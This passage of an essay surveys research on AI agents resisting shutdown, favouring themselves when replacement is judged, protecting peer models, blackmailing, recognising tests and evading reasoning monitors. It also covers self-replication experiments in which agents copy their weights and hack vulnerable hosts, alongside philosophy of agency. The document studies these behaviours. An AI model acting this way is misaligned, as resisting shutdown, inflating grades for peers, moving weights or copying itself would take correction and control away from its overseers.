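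A message telling an agent to stop could come from its operator, or somebody could have planted it in a file to sabotage the work. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature that proved who had sent the request. With this check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

They also ran a version without the check, and a smaller test in which they planted stop requests in data the agent read. The right response to a planted request was to carry on.

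| Model | Terminal-Bench, did not stop (check available) | Terminal-Bench, did not stop (no check) | SWE-chat, did not stop (check available) | Wrongly obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
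| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests to stop when it could not verify them, but none when it could. It also ignored almost all the planted requests. This looks much more like caution about messages from strangers than resistance to shutdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped, whether the request came from its operator or from a line in a data file.

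Caution doesn't explain all of the failures. About 61 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat, or roughly 180 of 21,000 trials, came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these may have been clumsy mistakes. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures for which the researchers classified a reason, the model agreed to stop, asked for no delay, and then chose the option to postpone.

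### Judging a successor, protecting a peer

A model can also resist replacement by giving bad advice. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with a slightly better one in 1,000 invented cases. Each model faced every case twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted a pair of answers as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the old system in the first role but installing the new one in the second, given identical figures.

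Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of decisions. The rate was 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4, 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, 20.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model choosing at random would score 25 per cent, but it would also decide against itself in both roles just as often, and this almost never happened. The bias was strongest when the new system was only slightly better. Models invented switching costs when they played the incumbent, then dismissed those costs when they played the new system.

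The models argued for whichever system they had been cast as, and a model that simply plays its part would score 100 per cent on this measure by favouring the old system in one role and the new one in the other. Migliarini and colleagues therefore also had the models judge as outsiders. The models' verdicts as the replacement matched their verdicts as outsiders fairly consistently, while their verdicts as the incumbent often did not. So most of the distortion came from the role that faced removal, but the models were still playing an assigned role.

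Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song, tested whether models would protect each other (Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). They asked one model to grade a second model's work or to manage the server holding the second model's weights. Doing the job properly would get the second model shut down. The researchers neither asked for protection nor stressed the importance of the task. All seven models protected their peers to some extent, for instance by inflating scores. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights to another server in up to 97 per cent.

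Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, called the tasks unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

Having a peer also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of runs when it was alone, but in 31 per cent when it had information about a peer. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its own shutdown would leave its peer without a partner.

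### Five explanations

If a model resists in order to finish its task, it should stop resisting once there is nothing left to finish. All three models in the Google DeepMind study behaved this way, and Biyani and colleagues' results are consistent with this. One of their six messages said only that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. This message produced the fewest failures in all three collections, even though it didn't tell the agent to stop. A warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget could have the opposite effect. Kimi K3 responded to one by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

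In 12 to 26 per cent of failures, depending on the collection, the models' outputs gave the importance of the task as the reason. A stated reason is not necessarily the real cause, but the cancellation result does not depend on stated reasons. Kahn also reports that a separate Google DeepMind study of March 2026 traced much of the earlier scheming to prompts that stressed the goal. Without that language, which companies almost never use, scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. Stressing the goal does not explain the peer experiments well, because in those the models protected each other at the expense of the task.

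If models resist shutdown because they are unsure which instruction ranks higher, telling them should stop the resistance. It largely did for o3, GPT-5 and Gemini. It did not for Grok 4, which still resisted in 67 per cent of runs after being told that shutdown mattered more than the task, or for the models that verified a request and then refused it. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, a version of Qwen3 showed the bias in 32 per cent of decisions when instructed to accept replacement, compared with 77 per cent without that instruction.

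Confusion and task completion are also hard to separate, because both fit the data. A reader of the DeepMind post objected that the models might understand that avoiding shutdown serves their task but give more weight to explicit instructions. One of the investigators replied that reasoning about one task is different from a general habit, acquired in training, of staying on whenever possible, and that the experiment is evidence only of the reasoning. The reader answered that this kind of reasoning is the concern, because a more capable model would apply it to more tasks. Confusion explains why a model does not obey, but a model that was only confused would have no reason to err so consistently toward continuing.

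A third possibility is that the model is playing a part from fiction. If so, its behaviour should depend on how much the situation resembles a story about a rebellious machine. Kutasov and colleagues favour a version of this explanation for Claude's blackmail. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, and they think that a model acting as an agent drew instead on what it had read about AI systems elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on stories about well-behaved AI systems, none of them about blackmail, reduced misconduct. Training on such stories together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

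The maths experiments are a problem for this account because they produced some of the highest rates of resistance with hardly any story. The evidence on dramatic wording is mixed. Chin reports that the models Palisade tested resisted more when told they would never run again, whereas the threat of being wiped and replaced made no difference to Gemini, o3 or o4-mini once their instructions were clear. Fiction may explain blackmail better than it explains why an agent carries on fixing a bug.

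Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, which could make them appear less or more resistant to shutdown than they would be in real use. Some may behave better when tested. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude blackmailed far more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real, and The Jerusalem Post reports the same tendency in other companies' models. Others may treat getting round the shutdown as the puzzle they are supposed to solve. Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge in 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply, and in 89 per cent of the rarer failures that followed a warning to comply.

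It is unclear whether telling a model that it is being tested changes the bias. Migliarini and colleagues added the words "This is an evaluation" to the instructions of two versions of Qwen3. The bias rose slightly in the ordinary version and fell by 13.5 points in the version that reasons at length before answering. But the second version's score varied by about 15 points between runs, so the fall may be due to chance.

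Biyani and colleagues made the test harder to spot. They had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79 even with the shutdown request included, about the same as transcripts of real use (0.81), while SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts scored 0.95 or more. If models behaved well only when they recognised a test, failures should have been most common on SWE-chat, but they were more common on Terminal-Bench and least common on SWE-bench. The collections differ in other ways too, so this result makes it less likely that recognition explains most of the good behaviour but does not rule it out.

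Newer models' ability to recognize tests remains a serious worry, because good results are weaker evidence when a model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested, though it improves on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra broke safety and security rules less readily than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the company's tests, but that it could evade the monitors that read its reasoning when researchers told it to try. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that the company would probably fail to catch the model if it covertly underperformed in tests.

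The last explanation is a general tendency to self-preservation. If it is right, models should resist even when no task is at stake and the instructions are clear, and they should resist more when the threat is permanent. It is supported by the blackmail that occurred when replacement was the only threat, and by Palisade's finding about models that would never run again. The evidence against it is that three models accepted being wiped and replaced in 2,000 runs, and that Gemini 3 Pro, when alone, disabled its own shutdown only 1 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to err in the opposite direction. When playing itself, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores.

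The peer experiments don't clearly support a survival drive either, because such a drive would not lead a model to protect others so much more readily than itself. Kahn reports that the researchers considered several explanations, including that the models were role-playing or that safety training had taught them too broad an idea of harm. The second explanation would fit Haiku 4.5, which objected to shutting down a peer on ethical grounds. Song says her team does not know the cause.

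### Loyalty to the mission, or departure from it?

Most of the resistance looks like excessive persistence at the assigned task. A model that keeps solving problems after a shutdown notice is doing what the user asked, but it is neglecting another part of its mission, since its makers also meant it to stop on request. In this kind of departure from a mission, the program keeps its goal but pursues it by means its makers would forbid. A model that ignores a message anyone could have sent, or chooses "postpone" by mistake, is neither persisting too far at its task nor departing from its mission.

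The peer experiments contain the clearest departures from an assigned task. Song's team asked for honest grades and got inflated ones, which nothing in the assignment called for. Blackmail in response to replacement alone may be another case, although a model playing the role of a cornered machine would explain it about as well as a new goal does. Both failures were already present when the test began, so neither shows a goal changing as an agent learns, which the original argument depends on.

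In Biyani and colleagues' data, resistance did not consistently grow as the work went on. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, partly because more models said they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench they peaked in the middle and then fell, and on SWE-chat they hardly changed. One would not expect this pattern if agents steadily came to value their own continuation. However, the test begins only when the request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant.

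## Does being only information stop a program from having aims of its own?

A program stored as a file on a disk is only information, and it does nothing until a computer runs it. But the models that resisted shutdown in experiments were running, and nobody who worries about them thinks that a stored file has aims. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) likewise defends artificial agents with a claim about running systems, not about algorithms in the abstract.

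People who object that a program is only information usually mean more than that. They may mean that a program does only what somebody told it to do, that its goals exist only in the minds of the people who use it, or that only a living body can have aims. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and each would rule out something different.

### Doing only what it is told

In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace warned readers against exaggerating the powers of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what "we know how to order it to perform".

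In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out everything that followed from his instructions. Anyone who thinks a machine can't surprise its programmer is assuming that people who know a fact see all its consequences at once. Turing expected critics to answer that the surprise came from his own mind, so the machine deserved no credit. He also asked whether anyone could be certain that their original work had not grown from what they had been taught.

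Turing's proposal for a learning machine is a better answer. He suggested writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly by reward and punishment, and he noted that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. This describes modern training fairly well. Developers specify the training procedure, but they may not know how to specify the goal that results. For example, the CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, though nobody had told it to.

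Lovelace's remark is still true of individual instructions, which a processor carries out exactly as written. But although every copy of the Morris worm followed its author's instructions, the worm did something he had not intended. An operator who knows that a program follows its instructions therefore still knows little about whether it will keep to its mission.

Human drives also come from outside the individual. Witten gives the example of the brain cells that regulate an animal's water. J. Z. Young called the properties of these cells "physical symbols" that represent the required amount. The same part of the brain regulates hunger and reproduction, and together with neighbouring regions it makes an animal defend itself against attack. This drive for self-preservation evolved without any animal choosing it.

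Unlike evolution, a programmer has purposes and gives a machine goals that serve them. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that an organism's goals arise within the organism, while an algorithm always acts on behalf of a person or an organisation. This is true of a spreadsheet but less convincing for the CoinRun agent, whose habit of going right served nobody's purpose. Jaeger could correctly reply that people supplied the training data and the objective. But the worry that software will abandon its mission requires only an aim that no operator set, and training can produce one by accident.

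### Goals in the minds of users

The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and English rules for which shapes to write in response to other shapes. If the rules were good enough, his answers could pass for a native speaker's, although he would understand none of them. Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position.

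In a passage that Witten quotes, Searle says that any intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them. Intentionality means being about something. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. On this view, the parcel agent's utility function is about parcels only because its makers interpret it that way, and the agent itself has no goal.

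John Haugeland, another philosopher, had complained a year earlier that "computers don't give a damn", which he thought was why they could not understand stories. He argued that only a being that cares who it is can care about guilt, achievement, or life and death. Witten asked in reply how anyone could test whether a machine that acted embarrassed had really felt embarrassed. That is a fair question, but a claim can be true even if it is hard to test, and Haugeland may well be right that programs don't care whether they survive. A program could still keep itself running without caring, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm.

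The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if treating it as though it has one helps people to predict what it will do, and that nothing deeper is necessary. He called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses it to define the most basic kind of goal as a state that a system aims for in many different situations and tries to maintain when something disturbs it. A chess program can be easier to predict if one assumes that it is trying to capture the queen. A pocket calculator has no state that it keeps seeking, so saying that it wants to add correctly doesn't help to predict what it will do. Dung stresses that these patterns exist in a system's behaviour whether or not anyone is watching.

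Searle and Dennett could agree about every move the chess program will make and still disagree about whether it has a goal. The dispute bears on whether machines understand anything, but it gives an operator no reason to expect the program to behave differently.

Dennett's test is easy to pass, and a thermostat passes it. Dung therefore treats a basic goal as only the start of agency and adds four other dimensions:

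- autonomy, which means starting to act without a prompt and, at a higher level, relying on what the system has learned;
- efficacy, which means affecting the world without a person as go-between;
- planning, which requires a learned grasp of which steps lead to later benefits;
- intentionality in a narrower sense than Searle's, which means acting for reasons.

According to Dung, ChatGPT doesn't start acting until somebody sends it a prompt, and a language model that only produces text lacks efficacy because a person has to act on what it writes. A scaffold, or software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its commands, can change both without changing the model's weights. The combined system can then act for hours with no further prompt, so it may be better to ask whether that system is an agent than whether the model alone is.

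### Goals that come from learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an agent must have learned its behaviour, which also rules out thermostats, because they learn nothing. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty, and learns to pick them out. Seeing red pellets puts its brain in a certain state, and that state now causes pecking because it accompanied red pellets in the past. Dretske said that the state represents red pellets to the bird. If he is right, nobody outside the bird has to supply the meaning, contrary to the idea that all such meaning is derived.

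Butlin thinks Dretske's test is still too easy. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by getting the right label after each guess. It passes Dretske's test, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. In Butlin's view, it lacks any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. Its answer for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. DQN's moves change what appears on the screen next, and a move that earns nothing now may be necessary for a high score later. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

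R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose opening a chest earns a reward of 10, picking up the key earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Once the system has learned that opening the chest is worth 10, the error for picking up the key is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The system raises its estimate for the key, and after enough repetitions it picks up the key because the key lets it open the chest. Butlin's test for having a goal is whether an agent has learned to choose outputs for what they contribute to later success. A robot whose programmer wrote in the route through a maze doesn't meet this test, even though each of its steps is useful.

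On this account, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect what it sees next. But developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, where an early command changes what the model faces later. Butlin's test seems to count those models as agents. He also holds that a system remains an agent after its training stops, because its behaviour still results from what it learned. The same reasoning should cover copies, since a copy's weights come from the original's training.

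Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead may act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) similarly defines an agent as something that can model what would happen if it acted in different ways, and it explicitly includes artificial systems. The parcel agent meets that definition whenever it compares two routes.

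We can learn little about a system's safety from such definitions, as one of Butlin's examples shows. An engineer could record what a reinforcement learning agent does in every situation and train a second system to imitate it, using the recorded actions as correct answers. Butlin says the imitation is not an agent, because its training was never sensitive to consequences. Yet the two could behave identically. If the original disabled its off switch, the imitation would too, and the operator would have the same problem even though the imitation had no goals.

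### Aims that need a living body

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, in the 1970s to explain what makes something alive. Their standard example is a cell. The cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and those parts make the cell. Its organisation persists while its matter constantly changes. By one estimate that Witten cites, a cell contains about 100,000 large molecules and replaces them all some 10,000 times during its life.

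Some writers extended autopoiesis to whole societies, but Varela restricted it to chemical processes, in which a system physically produces the components that renew it. The reason is that a cell's own chemistry builds a real boundary, its membrane, while the boundary of a club or a computer program may exist only in somebody's description. Witten points out that without material self-production, it is unclear how autopoiesis could explain a system's identity at all.

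Maturana and Varela did not originally use the idea to show that living things have goals. In the 1970s Varela wrote that life can be defined without purpose, which is part of an observer's description, and Maturana called some descriptions in terms of purpose fallacious. At first, therefore, they treated an animal's goals much as Searle treated a computer's. In 1981 Varela softened his view and accepted that a full account of living things must also explain them in terms of purpose and information.

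Later writers traced purpose to self-production. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for being an agent. An agent must separate itself from its surroundings as an individual through its own activity. It must cause some of its interactions with those surroundings, rather than only being pushed around by outside forces. And it must regulate its activity by a norm of its own, by which it can succeed or fail. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its norm comes from what it needs to stay alive, because it stops existing if it fails.

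Jaeger argues against artificial agents on similar grounds. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, the conditions inside the cell let them fold and assemble, and the resulting membrane maintains those conditions by controlling what goes in and out. Each process depends on the others. Candle flames and hurricanes also keep themselves going for a while, but they don't build the structures that sustain them. Jaeger holds that an organism's main goal is to continue this self-manufacture, that nobody had to give it that goal, and that a program has no such drive.

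He accepts that programs can have purposes and a limited kind of autonomy. He also accepts that a computer can simulate self-production, as von Neumann's work on self-reproducing patterns showed. But he cites mathematical arguments that no simulation of an organism can be complete. Even if those arguments are right, an incomplete simulation might leave out something other than aims.

Jaeger also argues that software differs from a cell in how it relates to hardware. Engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell the two are inseparable, because its genes do nothing without proteins that the genes themselves encode. This may be a good reason to deny that software is alive, but it doesn't make replication less of a concern. Because a program doesn't depend on one particular piece of matter, it can move to another host, whereas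 a cell can't leave its body and continue in another one.

He also argues that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, while algorithms work in a "small world" of well-defined data. Experiments can test this claim, unlike his claims about what agency is. If he is right, a program should fail when it meets a problem nobody has defined for it, which would limit how long it could last without its operators.

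Dung assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceptually possible, because a theory that excluded them could not describe how AI systems differ from one another. That is a sensible reason for choosing a definition, but it doesn't refute Jaeger's position and will not persuade someone who thinks that agency depends on life. The two approaches differ over a program that pays for its own hosting. Such a program stops running if it earns too little, so its failures can affect whether it continues. On Varela's strict view, though, it is no closer to having a body than a pocket calculator is, because it doesn't produce its own processor or memory.

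### Are computer viruses alive?

Computer viruses are a good test of the connection between life and self-preservation because they copy themselves and can be very hard to remove. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) compares them with a published list of nine properties of living things.

| Property of life | What Spafford found in computer viruses |
|---|---|
| A pattern in space and time, not a particular object | Nearly matches, though it is questionable whether the pattern exists in space |
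| Self-reproduction | They copy themselves, but the computer does the work |
| A stored description of itself | The clearest match, since the code serves as the template for each copy |
| Metabolism | None, because the computer uses the energy |
| Interaction with the environment | Yes, they examine and alter their hosts |
| Interdependent parts | Removing a part usually disables them, but reassembling the parts restores them |
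| Stability when conditions change | Yes, often more than commercial software |
| Ability to evolve | No, because programmers make the changes |
| Growth | Yes, with infected systems roughly doubling each year |

Spafford concluded that computer viruses are not alive, and that nobody could make them alive without drastically changing the definition of "life". He based his doubt about whether they reproduce on a comparison with the blueprints for a photocopier. Someone could build a photocopier from the blueprints and use it to copy them, but that would not make the blueprints an agent. The comparison supports the objection that a program is only information. It also seems to count against biological viruses being alive, since they rely on a cell's machinery to make copies, but scientists disagree about whether they are.

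On metabolism, Spafford argues that a computer would use the same energy if it were running a game. Modern processors use less power when idle, so a virus can add to the electricity bill, but his main point still stands because it is the computer that uses the energy. Stephen Hawking gave this criterion less weight, arguing in a speech reported by The Independent that viruses meet the usual definitions of life despite lacking a metabolism.

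Spafford also objected that if viruses are alive, some part of the computers or programs around them must be artificial life too. Ackley is open to that conclusion, and asks whether anyone wants to argue that the growing world of connected computers is not artificial life.

Evolution is the criterion on which technology has changed most. Spafford thought that a virus able to evolve new functions would need to be far larger than most of the programs it infected, and perhaps too large to run on enough hosts. An agent built on a language model can rewrite its own scaffold, and its weights can be very large, which fits Spafford's expectation about size.

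None of this affects how a virus spreads. Spafford describes viruses that hid by returning false information to programs that scanned for them, and one called DenZuk that overwrote copies of another virus, Brain. Their programmers wrote these behaviours, and the viruses needed no aims to carry them out. Spafford also expected existing viruses to keep spreading for many years even if nobody wrote new ones. Butlin mentions a philosopher's example of something that persists without being a program, a leak in a gas hose that lasts because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it.

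### One worm, nine descriptions

The Xerox worm, which replaced its lost segments, illustrates these differences. Witten classified it himself, but the other descriptions below are inferred from each writer's general position.

| Position | What the worm is doing |
|---|---|
| Lovelace | Carrying out its programmers' orders and originating nothing |
| Searle | Nothing that is about survival, except in the minds of the people who wrote it or watch it |
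| Haugeland | Replacing segments without caring whether it survives |
| Dennett | Pursuing the goal of keeping up its number of segments, because this predicts how it responds to losses |
| Dung | Pursuing a goal in a minimal sense, without learned planning or reasons |
| Butlin | Performing a useful function without being an agent, because it never learned to do so |
| Witten | Maintaining itself autonomously, with survival as a weak sort of goal |
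| Varela | Something other than autopoiesis, because it produces no material parts |
| Jaeger | Imitating agency while serving the people who built it |

If somebody switches off a segment, the worm replaces it, whichever of the nine descriptions we use. An operator who wants to stop the worm needs to know how it detects lost segments and which machines it can reach, but doesn't need to answer the philosophical question.

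But a careless description can lead to bad predictions. Saying that the worm "wants to survive" correctly suggests that it will replace a lost segment, but wrongly suggests that it will resist an order to stop. When Shoch and Hupp sent their emergency message, every running segment quit. It is more accurate to say that the worm maintained its segments until it received that message. Similarly, the PlugX worm kept spreading for years but contained a command to delete itself. Dennett's approach can handle both cases if people revise the goal they attribute to a program when its behaviour doesn't fit.

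### What would it take to set its own goals?

If Lovelace's objection were sound for learning systems, no program could acquire an aim that nobody had ordered, and the argument about drift would fail at premise 3. The evidence from training is against this. If Searle's objection is sound, premises 3 and 4 would need rewording to say that software comes to behave as if it had a new goal, but that behaviour would be no easier to stop. If aims require a living body, programs lack an organism's drive to survive for its own sake. They could still avoid shutdown because it interferes with a task, because they imitate people, or because selection has favoured copies that last.

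An agent is self-determining in the full sense only if it chooses the goals it pursues for their own sake. The CoinRun agent acquired a goal its designers had not intended, but it did not choose that goal, just as people do not choose their phobias.

It is hard to see how anyone could choose a final goal from nothing. Suppose the parcel agent considers replacing deliveries with some other final goal. If it chooses the goal that would get the most parcels delivered, it is still pursuing deliveries. If it uses another standard, it already cares about that standard, and somebody or something must have given it that one too. If it uses no standard, the choice is random. Witten noticed the same difficulty when he wrote that he could not easily see how a program's goals could avoid being planted unless they were random in some sense. People face this difficulty too, so if self-determination requires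 a choice with no starting point, neither programs nor people have it.

Jaeger offers a more achievable standard, which bacteria meet. He argues that self-determination comes from an organism's ability to build and maintain the processes that keep it going, so that its behaviour originates in its own organisation. If he is right about what self-determination requires, software in its present form cannot have it.

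Dung proposes that an agent with beliefs acts for its own reasons if it can recognise them as reasons, reflect on them, and then endorse or revise them. The agent's goals can come from someone else. A person who grew up wanting to please her parents, for example, can examine that wish as an adult and decide how much weight to give it. Dung's account doesn't assume that the agent is conscious, though he acknowledges that this is controversial.

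A language model can write a critique of its instructions, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it refused to help shut down other models. It is harder to establish whether the critique caused the refusal, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Dung suggests studying a system's statements about its reasoning together with its internal representations, which could provide better evidence than either alone. Even a program whose critiques were shown to affect its actions might examine its original mission and decide to keep it.

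## Does needing hardware and an operating system keep a program dependent?

Every copy of a program needs a host computer, and people supply everything that computer needs. They make the processor and memory, pay for the electricity, repair the network and replace disks that fail. They also install the operating system, which can end any process on the machine or prevent one from starting. If people stopped doing this, every program would eventually stop running as the computers failed.

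Programs do depend on people, but that is different from being under their control. City dwellers depend on farmers for every meal, yet farmers cannot easily stop one city dweller from eating. Similarly, a government could stop any worm by cutting off the country's electricity, but that would also cut power to hospitals. Needing hardware and an operating system therefore keeps a program under human control only if people can withdraw support from it without withdrawing support from everything else.

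### Some host or a particular host

A program always needs a host, but one that can run on any of a million machines is much harder to stop than one that needs a particular machine. A tapeworm also needs a host, yet the species survives the death of any one animal because its eggs reach others. Similarly, cleaning one computer of PlugX, the worm that kept spreading after its operators abandoned it, left all the others infected.

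Language-model agents can run their own model or depend on one that a company runs. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents that copy themselves but have no model of their own, and instead send requests over the internet to a leading commercial model. The company that runs the model could disable every copy at once if it could recognise their requests. The post predicts that the distinction will blur as open-weight models improve and such agents begin to run their own.

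In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic consider an agent that has its own weights. The agent would carry them from host to host, or download them again from a public website, and run on whatever machine it had taken over. They write that it would be hard to shut down because there is "no centralized point to shut off".

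People may also keep a program running because they like what it does. The mathematical biologist alexwasburne, in *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, points out that tools have long multiplied with human help. An obsidian blade cannot copy itself, but people made more blades and went on to make many other kinds of sharp tool. A program that earns money for the owner of its host can benefit from human help in the same way. Its dependence on people makes it more likely to last, because those who could switch it off want to keep it running.

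### What a replicator would need

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks for testing whether language-model agents could replicate by themselves. They divided the problem into four abilities, and people can interfere with each one: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, copying the agent onto new hardware, and staying there for a long time.

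| Need | Where a replicator might get it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Its own copy, or a public download | The developer, if the weights exist only on its servers; the website, for downloads; nobody, for copies already in circulation |
| Computing | Rented servers or other people's devices | Cloud companies and the devices' owners |
| Access or money | Badly secured machines, earnings or fraud | Manufacturers that fix weaknesses; banks and payment services |
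| Persistence | Restarting after interruptions, or having copies elsewhere | Owners, internet providers and security companies |
| Power and a network | Whatever the host already uses | Utilities and internet providers, though a general cut-off would harm everybody |

Developers have the firmest control over a closed model, because nobody can run it without the weights. They give up that control permanently when they publish the weights. Stopping a replicator then depends on many people who may not know they are hosting it. An operating system can end the process at once, but only if a person or another program gives the command. The owner of a cheap television box has little reason to check what it is running.

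### Copying to order

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first of a series of experiments. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* notes that OpenAI and Google had given their own leading models the lowest rating for self-replication risk. The researchers used two less capable open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine of ten, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. With so few trials, Llama's true rate could be between about 19 and 81 per cent.

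The researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them a scaffold for running commands. The models worked out the steps without further help. When a file was missing or two programs conflicted, the models fixed the problem, ended the conflicting process or restarted the system.

The researchers also tried two variations. In one, they set the agent up to copy itself if it discovered that it was about to be shut down. In the other, they told it to make a copy that would make further copies. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critical forum post, says that the success rates for these variations are unclear. It calls the basic task rather trivial because it takes about 30 steps of the kind that language models already do well, mostly to move a running model to another file system. But it accepts that the agents copied both their weights and their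 scaffold and adapted when something went wrong. By the end of 2024, therefore, fairly ordinary models could copy themselves and start the duplicate if nothing stopped them.

In March 2025 the same group reported that models with only 14 billion parameters (individual weights), small enough to run on a good home computer, could copy themselves and run on other machines. The group also ran the test in which an agent, told to keep a system operating through an update, copied itself to another device. *Self replication AI already can do it* quotes a notice, in a file the agent read, that the old version would be permanently shut down "due to the self-replication risk of the current AI system". Nobody instructed the agent to copy itself, but the notice mentioned self-replication, so the test is weaker evidence than it first appears that an agent will think of copying itself unprompted.

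In RepliBench (2025), Black and colleagues concluded more cautiously that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, though the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, where the work was done, reports that the models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud company's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto that hardware and keep their access to it. One of the harder tasks required an agent to copy itself across several machines so that each copy could do the same. The institute also warns that a model could pass every component task and still fail to combine the components.

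### Getting into the next machine

The Fudan agents already had permission to use the machines. In May 2026, Palisade Research tested whether agents could get into a machine without permission (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The agent had to exploit a weakness in a web application, then start a copy of a model on the compromised host, along with the agent's scaffold and instructions.

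Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in up to 33 per cent of attempts, using a single A100, a type of data-centre graphics chip. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but this was not strictly self-replication, because they installed Qwen's weights while their own stayed on their companies' servers. The Qwen results are more relevant because a successful copy had everything it needed to attack another machine. Palisade found that these copies could make further copies.

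Palisade supplied much of what the agents needed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the researchers told the models to replicate, gave them the tools and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable systems. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compares such test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the research is useful, but that the outcome could be much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Watkins, another sceptic, told Live Science that the models' size and resource needs were also obstacles.

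Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, expects that soon nobody will be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it will be able to copy itself to thousands of computers. His forecast is compatible with O'Reilly's criticism, because Ladish is predicting what later agents will do, while O'Reilly is describing how the tested agents would do against a defended network today. Palisade's experiment is evidence that an agent can complete the sequence, but not that nobody could stop it, because no defenders were trying.

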